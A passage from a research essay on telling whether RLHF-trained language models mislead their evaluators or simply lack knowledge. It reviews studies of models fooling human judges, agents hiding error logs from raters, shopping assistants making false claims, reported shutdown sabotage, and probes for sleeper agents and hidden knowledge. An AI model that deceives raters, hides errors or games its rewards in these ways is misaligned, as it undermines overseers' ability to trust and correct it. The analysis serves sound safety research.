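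Skill is harder to establish. For questions with open-ended answers, the investigator can draw many samples and check whether any are correct. This doesn't work for two-option questions, because a model that guesses four times will be right at least once 94% of the time. A better test is to train a copy of the starting policy on the same inputs and reward only correct answers. If its accuracy rises on new questions, the original training could also have made the model more accurate. If it doesn't, the model may lack the skill, or the training recipe may be poor.

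The finished model needs testing too, because fine-tuning can damage skills that the starting policy had. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI often lack controls for simpler explanations. In one of its examples, researchers reported that models sabotaged their own shutdown, which the researchers interpreted as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

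### People judging answers before and after RLHF

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how important this check is. Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY benchmark and another to solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark. For each reading question, the model chose between two options and argued for its choice. They trained this model once with a reward model built from human ratings of such arguments (the task-specific reward) and once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences (the general reward). The programming reward was the two-test proxy described earlier. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

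They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
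|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False-positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False-positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in false-positive rate | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The paper's abstract says the false-positive rate rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

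Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Both versions of the model were right on 100 of them and wrong on another 100. They calculated the false-positive rates only from questions that both versions got wrong, which guards against a change in the mix of errors but leaves about 100 questions per comparison. If we treat the judgments as independent, each rise has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true rise in programming could plausibly be between 5 and 32 points.

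Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the programmers spent slightly longer checking programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. These programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the program from the model after RLHF passed every test the programmers wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3%, yet people could easily spot its mistake because the faulty step was in a separate, clearly named function. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the evidence invented after RLHF was more believable.

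Wen and colleagues also partly checked the models' capacity by training them on true correctness instead of the proxy rewards. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. They concluded that the flawed rewards had taught the models to exploit people. But a rise in average accuracy doesn't show how many questions a model could have answered correctly. In the reading task, a model might have improved by learning clues in the wording of the options, without using the passage.

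### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique of this experiment in December 2025. They had planned to build on the original code, and they reproduced its main pattern in the reading task with the general reward: reward rose while accuracy fell. But their trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

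Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. The code limited passages to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although they averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so usually neither the model nor its evaluator had enough information to determine which answer was right.

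Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Finally, they kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but shortened the model's stories again and gave the reward model no stories.

| | Story cut short | Full story |
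|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompts | Reward rose, accuracy slipped from about 52% to 50% | Nobody ran this; an average story exceeds Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens |
| Newer model and prompts | Accuracy stayed near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that the missing text made a large difference to accuracy. The left column shows that the missing text can't fully explain the original result, because the reward hacking did not return when the stories were cut short again. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but Chandna and colleagues did not test them separately. Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which is more than their results support.

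Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only if reward rose while accuracy fell, which also makes it difficult to detect in this task. A model guessing between two options will stay near 50% accuracy however its arguments change, and even in the original experiment accuracy fell by only about 2 points. The model could have learned to write much more convincing arguments for its guesses without meeting the definition. Human judges could have tested this, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

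The run with full stories has the same gap. An accuracy of 72% leaves 28% of the answers wrong, and nobody has tested whether people find those answers harder to reject. Suppose the false-positive rate had still risen from 47% to 70%. People would have been worse at catching wrong answers, but the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because fewer answers were wrong.

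### Was the limited information realistic?

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considers the limited information an intentional and realistic part of the design. The team replied that people with little time can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article is a fair imitation of them. The team had not prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. They added that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

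This is a reasonable defence of a poorly informed evaluator, but a weaker one of a poorly informed model, since a busy rater is no reason to withhold the story from the model that has to answer. The reward models also had less information than the people they stood in for, who had the passage for three minutes. The first author pointed out that human judges in an earlier study of AI debate hadn't seen the full story either. But those judges had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

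Wen and colleagues' human measurements are still valid after the critique. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and nothing in the code changes what they were shown or how they judged it. But the critique does undermine the claim that this happens under ordinary RLHF. Most of the wrong answers in the reading task probably occurred because the model couldn't read the whole story, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive its errors would become if it could.

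The programming result is better evidence of exploitation, because the starting model could solve about 35% of the problems. However, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements and limited each program to 384 tokens. The model may have written dense, unreadable code partly to fit that limit. Chandna and colleagues explored this task only briefly, but they would be surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. An easy test would be to recalculate the false-positive rates using only problems whose full statement and reference solution fitted within the limits. If the rates still rose, missing information would be an unlikely cause.

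Incapacity may also explain why a probe failed in the same experiment. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had identified flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write bad code when a trigger was present. The method's AUC was 0.993 on the sleeper agent, but on the RLHF-trained model it did little better than guessing, even after a search for the best settings. They concluded that unintended misleading behaviour may differ from behaviour that researchers train in on purpose. But a sleeper agent has to detect its trigger, which creates an internal signal that a probe can pick up. A model that has learned to pass two simple tests may have no internal information about whether its program is correct. To separate these explanations, investigators would have to try the probe on problems that the model can demonstrably solve.

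### When raters see only part of what happened

A model can also have all the information it needs while its raters do not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent never attempted it or failed and hid the error.

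As an invented example, suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log reports the error and −7 if the agent hides it, while making no attempt is worth 0. A rater who sees nothing in the log might think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent made no attempt. The rater would then value the outcome at 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7, so hiding the failure looks 4.3 points better than reporting it, although it is really 2 points worse. Hiding stops looking better only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

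The general result follows from a short argument. Let *J* be the average true value of what a policy does, and *J*_obs the average value that raters would infer from what they see. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate outcomes, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

*J*_obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

RLHF with unlimited data finds a policy that maximizes *J*_obs. If neither this policy nor a policy that maximizes *J* is best on both measures, the RLHF policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the other policy. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the RLHF policy, so its *E*⁺ must be higher, its *E*⁻ must be lower, or both.

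Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up some true value to make its good work visible. An agent with suspicious raters might fill the log with unwanted details to prove that the installation worked. An investigator who measures only false positives would miss this, because the raters are better informed even though the work is worse.

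More labels don't solve the problem, since the proof assumes unlimited labels. A better model of the rater can help. In four small test cases, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater saw and believed, and it found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no set of comparisons could reveal how much the rater would have minded the suppression.

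The theory assumes that the policy itself sees everything. It therefore describes a model that could have been honest, unlike the model in the reading experiment, which was usually guessing.

### Varying what the model knows

In an experiment that comes close to these conditions, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features, while the customers had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and rated the assistant before learning whether the purchase met the customers' needs. During training, satisfaction rose while the actual value of the purchases fell.

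*Machine Bullshit* tested such an assistant in 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. In one version, the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it left the feature unspecified. When the feature was unspecified, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

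Missing information can't explain the second increase. Nor can a basic lack of skill, because before RLHF the same model correctly reported the missing feature 61.9% of the time. RLHF multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 16 when the assistant knew the truth, and the odds of an unfounded claim by about 21 when it didn't. So ignorance made the bluffing somewhat worse, but the assistant also bluffed without it. The model was evidently capable of answering honestly. Liang and colleagues also trained assistants on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. One of these assistants truthfully told a customer that no product had the required screen resolution, while its conventionally trained counterpart claimed that two did.

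The main limitation is that an AI system supplied the training ratings. The experiment shows that a model with the right information can learn to exploit a simulated customer. Wen and colleagues tested real people, but their model often lacked the information. An experiment with human judges and a fully informed model would be much stronger evidence than either study.

### A short information audit

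An investigator can carry out most of these checks before paying anyone to judge answers.

| Check | How to carry it out | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input settles the answer | Read a random sample exactly as the model received it in training | Treat the errors as incapacity until a run with full inputs shows otherwise |
| A complete answer fits the output limit | Count how many reference answers exceed the limit | Don't attribute terse or tangled answers to the evaluator |
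| The model can use the information | Reward a copy for correct answers only, and compare it with a copy that never sees the source text | Any gain may come from clues in the wording, or the task may be too hard |
| The training evaluator can recognize a right answer | Give its exact inputs to an expert with no time limit | Don't generalize the result to better-informed evaluators |
| The human judges and the training evaluator have similar information | Compare what each of them sees | Measure separately how often each accepts wrong answers |
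| The effect remains where the model could have been right | Recalculate the false-positive rates on questions that pass the other checks | The evidence supports bluffing under incapacity, not a preference for convincing errors over available truths |

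## Probing for the correct answer inside the model

Even if a model could have learned to answer correctly, it may not have had the right answer when it gave a wrong one. Researchers look for that answer in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text. If a simple classifier can read the right answer from these numbers, researchers often say the model "knows" it, though this means only that the information is present in a form the classifier can use.

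### Building a probe

Suppose an investigator wants to find out whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones that are otherwise as similar as possible, such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Peru".
2. Feed each statement to the model and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Each statement is now a list *h* of perhaps 4,000 numbers.
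3. Fit a linear classifier, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Test the classifier on kinds of statement that it hasn't seen.

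The investigator repeats this for each layer and uses separate data to choose the best one. The fourth step is necessary because a probe trained only on cities may have learned something about cities rather than about truth. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used six sets of statements, on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. A probe was trained on five sets and tested on the sixth, with each set serving as the test set once. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy ranged from 77% to 97%.

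If most of the right answers in the training examples come from easy questions and most of the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe may learn to recognize hard questions rather than wrong answers. To avoid this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) chose questions the model had answered correctly, then sampled more answers to each until one was wrong. Every question then supplied one right and one wrong answer, so the probe couldn't use difficulty to tell them apart.

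### Cheaper ways to look for the answer

A probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. For a yes-or-no question, an investigator who can see output probabilities can compute the margin instead:

margin = log P(YES) − log P(NO)

A model that picks the likelier word answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so its answer doesn't show how large the margin was. If valid arguments get margins around 5 and invalid ones around 3, the model answers YES to both, but the margins separate them perfectly.

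An investigator who can see only the model's text can sample repeatedly, as in the earlier test of skill, or ask in another format. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same facts in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that venue. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the direction of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple choice, most of the 13 models tested did better on the reversed questions, and the rest did about equally well on both. A model that fails to produce an answer may therefore still recognize it.

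Another option is to give the model the start of the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) supplied only the first token to 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens lowered accuracy, so the improvement depended on supplying the right one.

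The cue also gives away part of the answer, as "Can" would for someone trying to guess the capital of Australia. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, which suggests that they recognized the correct answers. But a corrected answer on its own doesn't show that the answer was already in the model.

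### A model that always answers yes

These methods can give very different results for the same model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest were invalid because of a single change, such as negating a claim.

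The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, and a linear probe reached 0.964. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training.

The margins were all above zero, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, again fitting it on 29 structures and testing it on the remaining one. This change alone raised accuracy to 81%. The adjusted rule accepts a conclusion only if the model assigns YES at least 19 times the probability of NO. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

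Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. It brought the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the problems kept largely the same ranking. The examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins relative to the threshold, without making the model much better at logic.

| Task and model | The model's answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
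|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6 billion parameters | Always YES, 50% right | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 93.2% right | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 84.8% right | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Short routes, 0.6 billion | Always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Long routes, 0.6 billion | Always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The largest model's accuracy was lower because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. When Villuri and colleagues restricted the model to those two words, it was right 94.3% of the time.

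Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance. In the first, seen in the logic test, the threshold was in the wrong place but the margin still ranked the problems well, so adjusting the threshold once corrected most of the answers. In the second, a probe finds the answer but the margin doesn't, because the model computes the answer without using it in its output. Moving the threshold won't help in this case. In the third, neither the probe nor the margin finds the answer. There may be nothing to recover, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

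The routes in the table come from a test in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. For routes of four to six moves, the probe and the margin were both close to chance, which fits a model that never worked out the ant's position. For routes of two or three moves, the probe did noticeably better than the margin. This was the closest the experiments came to finding an answer that the model computes but doesn't use.

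A margin can also be informative but backwards. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The model had apparently attached the letters to the wrong verdicts. Reversing the letters would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

### Was the habit of saying yes a product of feedback?

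Preference training didn't create the model's offset toward YES. When Villuri and colleagues tested the base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it also answered YES almost every time. Its margin ranked the problems with an AUC of 0.91, but its average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Without the base model's results, an investigator might conclude that human feedback had taught the model to agree with everything, because people like agreement and the probe showed that the correct verdict was available inside the model.

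Later training might have made the offset worse, since it was 4.6 standard deviations in the tuned model. But the two models received differently formatted prompts, and the tuned model's ranking got much worse with the base model's prompt, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset and was right 91.4% of the time. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset comes from pretraining in small models and disappears with scale. However, if Qwen3's developers used text from tuned models in pretraining, as the Qwen-2.5 developers did, the base model could have acquired the offset from an older assistant's text.

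### Facts that models encode but rarely state

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the model's output probabilities. They used problems whose prompts contained all the information the model needed. Gekhman and colleagues instead tested recall of obscure facts and found a larger gap between probes and outputs.

They asked three instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The score could be the model's probability of producing the answer, its probability of judging the answer correct when asked, or the output of a probe.

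One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and its probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly. When asked to judge each answer, the model ranked five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

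On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct.

A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because the measure compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't change it. It looks more like the model encodes these answers but doesn't use them in its output.

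Researchers can't usually probe the largest commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues relied on behaviour. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly and 11–12% when allowed to reason first.

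Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on just one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The passages may also have contained hints, although the researchers tried to choose facts that would be hard to guess. Still, the result makes it risky to blame a large model's factual error on missing knowledge just because it failed one question.

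A model can have an internal signal that its answer is wrong without having a better one, so such a signal is weaker evidence than a signal for the right answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers to trivia questions. It approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe applied just after each answer predicted which errors the model would detect better than the model's stated confidence did. But when the model replaced a wrong answer, the probe only weakly predicted whether the new one would be right (AUC 0.614).

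### What knowing better implies about the cause

A base model can know the right answer and give a wrong one, even though no training has taught it to tell people what they would accept. The same pattern in another model is therefore not enough to show that training taught it to do so. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, probed LLaMA-7B, a base model, on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Their best probe distinguished true from false answers 83.3% of the time, and they report a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

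That figure probably overstates the gap. Classifying an answer is easier than writing one, and the researchers split question–answer pairs at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test data. But they also had evidence that models could use the information. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, shifting activations in the direction associated with truth raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

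Pretraining encourages a model both to represent which claims are true and sometimes to output false ones. Distinguishing true claims from false ones helps the model predict text, because a physics textbook and a page about superstitions continue differently. But the model is also rewarded for matching whichever text it is continuing. It can represent that breaking a mirror has no effect on luck and still predict "seven years of bad luck", because that is what people usually write.

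The opposite inference fails too. A model that doesn't know the answer can still learn to exploit its evaluator, as the shopping assistants tested in *Machine Bullshit* did when they claimed that products had features their information left unspecified. All four combinations are therefore plausible:

| | Inherited error | Exploiting error |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the right answer** | A base model represents the truth about broken mirrors but repeats the superstition because it is common in text | A shopping assistant sees that a product lacks a feature but claims otherwise because customers rewarded such claims |
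| **The model doesn't know** | Almost every page a model has read about coughing and heart attacks repeats the myth, so it has learned only the myth | A shopping assistant has no information about the feature but claims that the product has it because customers rewarded such claims |

The strength of a probe result as evidence about the cause depends on how often models know the right answer when they make each kind of error. Nobody has measured these rates, but suppose for illustration that models know the right answer in 70% of exploiting errors and 50% of inherited ones. If an investigator initially considers the two causes equally likely, finding the right answer inside the model raises the probability of exploitation from 50% to only 58%, because 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58. Not finding it lowers the probability to 38%.

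The probe's result is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the model already has the answer, a different prompt, threshold or reward may get it to give that answer. Otherwise, the remedies for incapacity apply.

### Comparing readings before and after training

An investigator can learn more about the cause by running the same probe on the starting policy and the finished model. If the right answer is equally easy to find in both but the error has become more common, training has changed the model's answers without removing its knowledge. Both exploitation and amplified bias fit this pattern, and the error's rate in the starting policy helps to distinguish them. If the starting policy already had a gap between its knowledge and its answers, as the small Qwen model did, feedback didn't create it. If the right answer has become harder to find, training may have damaged the model's knowledge.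 If neither version contained the right answer but false claims increased, the model has probably learned to make confident claims without the information to support them.

*Machine Bullshit* made a comparison of this kind without a probe. The researchers estimated a model's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, then compared that belief with what the model told customers. Their index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. A probe would be a useful check, because RLHF could also have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

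The two readings have to be comparable. Du and colleagues found that a probe trained on base Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well on the tuned versions as probes trained on those versions, and sometimes better, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on all six sets of statements. Ordinary tuning therefore seems to leave the model's internal representation of truth largely intact.

Other kinds of training can do more to change the direction that separates true from false statements. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broad misbehaviour. In one such model, this direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original model's (1 would mean no change). They therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and rescaled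 its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

Their results show that a single probe score can mislead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then probed it on false claims those figures would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. Fine-tuning raised the claims' score by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. Without the earlier score, the final one, nearly halfway to true, might suggest that the role had partly changed the model's beliefs. When challenged, the role-playing model defended such claims only 14% of the time. With emergent misalignment, by contrast, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims on which it was challenged.

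Reward training can also make a model's answers better match the facts it has stored. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made stored facts easier to recall, without adding new ones, if the model already produced them occasionally. An investigator who suspects exploitation can therefore use as a control the copy from the earlier test of skill, which was rewarded only for correct answers. If both this copy and the finished model still encode the right answers, but only the finished model gives more wrong ones, the difference probably comes from what the suspect evaluator rewarded.

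## Other explanations for a positive or negative probe result

A probe learns whatever feature best separates its training examples. If that feature only correlates with the truth, the probe can score well without detecting the truth itself, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the model encoded the right answer despite its error. A probe can also miss an answer that the model does encode. Investigators can check for most of these mistakes with a specific control.

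### Clues in the visible text

Besides their yes-or-no logic test, Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions in their own words and trained probes to predict which ones two AI judges had labeled correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the written answers, such as length, format and completeness. By the stricter of two standards, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models usually failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, which can be seen in the text without looking at activations.

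Careless labels can also produce a positive probe result. When Villuri and colleagues judged correctness by keywords, 15.7% of answers passed, compared with 5.5% under the AI judges' strict standard. A keyword score depends partly on things like length, so a probe that detects length can predict the score without any information about correctness. Testing the probe on new kinds of problem didn't reveal this, because the keyword score had the same flaw there. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs.

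Restricting the model to one-word answers removes these clues, but the question may contain others. In the yes-or-no test, a probe reached 0.962 when the model was given the premises and the conclusion, and 0.817 when it was given only the conclusion, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. The gap was much wider for invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what (0.915 with the premises, 0.592 without). These cases are better evidence that the model worked out what followed from the premises.

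### Difficulty, and what another model's activations reveal

Probes that predict whether a model is about to answer correctly may only be detecting hard questions. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe applied before the answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Masked by Consensus* by giving the same questions to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and another on Gemma's to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. If Llama's activations contain information about its own success that Gemma's lack, the first probe should do better. Across the full test sets, it had no consistent advantage.

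One weakness of this comparison is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so anything in Gemma's activations that predicts Gemma's success will usually predict Llama's too. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues rescored the probes using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did about 5% better, with an advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics they still had no advantage.

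The 5% is not a gain in accuracy. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC that the model's own activations closed:

gap closed = (own AUC − best other AUC) / (1 − best other AUC)

In a version of the analysis that added a larger Qwen model, the probe on Gemma's own activations beat the best other model by 0.034 AUC on one set of trivia questions, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply an AUC, averaged over layers, of about 0.50 for the best other model and 0.53 for Gemma. Even at the best layer, Gemma's own activations reached only about 0.56, so neither probe was of much practical use on the questions where the models differed.

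Even this small gap may overstate how much information a model's activations contain about its own success. On these questions, the other model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any information the other model's activations contain about its own success predicts the opposite of the target's result and lowers the score of the probe that uses them. The result still shows that activations contain some model-specific information about factual recall.

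An investigator who claims that a model "knew its answer was wrong" should run this comparison. It matters less for a claim that the model encodes a particular fact, because two models can encode the same fact, such as the capital of Australia.

### Recall instead of truth

A probe may detect whether the model retrieved something from memory, regardless of whether it was true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, two names that often occur together in text. A model that has learned this association may produce the true statement that Obama taught law in Chicago, but it may also produce the false statement that he was born there. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city.

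Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind from correct answers.

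| Signal in Llama-3-8B | AUC for associated errors | AUC for unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting rule, which selects errors that depend heavily on the name. But Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they altered activations at points the rule didn't use. The experiment covers only short factual completions in two fairly small models, so it doesn't rule out a probe that could separate associated errors from correct answers.

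The finding complicates the diagnosis because many inherited errors probably come from associations in the training data. If web pages often mention coughing alongside heart attacks, a model may retrieve a myth linking the two in much the same way as it retrieves a fact. A negative probe result is then weak evidence that the model lacked the right answer. A positive result may mean that the model retrieved nothing, which fits a made-up answer better than a model that had the right answer and withheld it.

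Associated errors also need a different remedy. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones. After the same training with associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

### What people believe

People usually supply the labels used to train a probe, so the probe can learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true. Christiano and colleagues describe this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show, and a second part, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter is trained on situations simple enough for people to answer these questions confidently.

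The reporter could learn to be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates the predictor's internal representation of events into an answer. It could instead learn to be a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give identical answers whenever that person would be right. If a thief tampers with the camera so that the video looks normal, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

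Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 statements and are wrong about 50 of them:

| | Probe that tracks the truth | Probe that tracks human belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human labels | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 950 statements people judge correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 50 they judge wrongly | 100% | 0% |

An investigator who chooses the probe or layer that best matches the labels would choose the wrong one.

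This limits any use of probes, but it is especially damaging when the aim is to find errors that exploit human judgment, because those are by definition errors that people accept. A human simulator would rate the false answer as true, so the investigator would conclude that the model believed it and would mistake exploitation for an inherited error or incapacity. The probe would work on errors that people can already spot, but it is least needed for those.

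Penalizing human simulators directly is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among events that fit the video.

There is some evidence that models represent truth and belief separately. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish false claims that people of a past era believed from false claims that they didn't. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to their truth probe's. A probe could therefore realistically be a human simulator, but it should be distinguishable from a truth probe. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which would make its results on plausible falsehoods hard to interpret.

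### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

One proposed remedy is to train the probe only on questions easy enough for people to label correctly, then apply it to harder ones. This removes the labelling mistakes that favour a human simulator. The probe could still be a human simulator, though, because a probe that reports what people would say and one that reports the truth give the same correct answers on easy questions. Whether the probe still tracks the truth on harder questions has to be tested by experiment.

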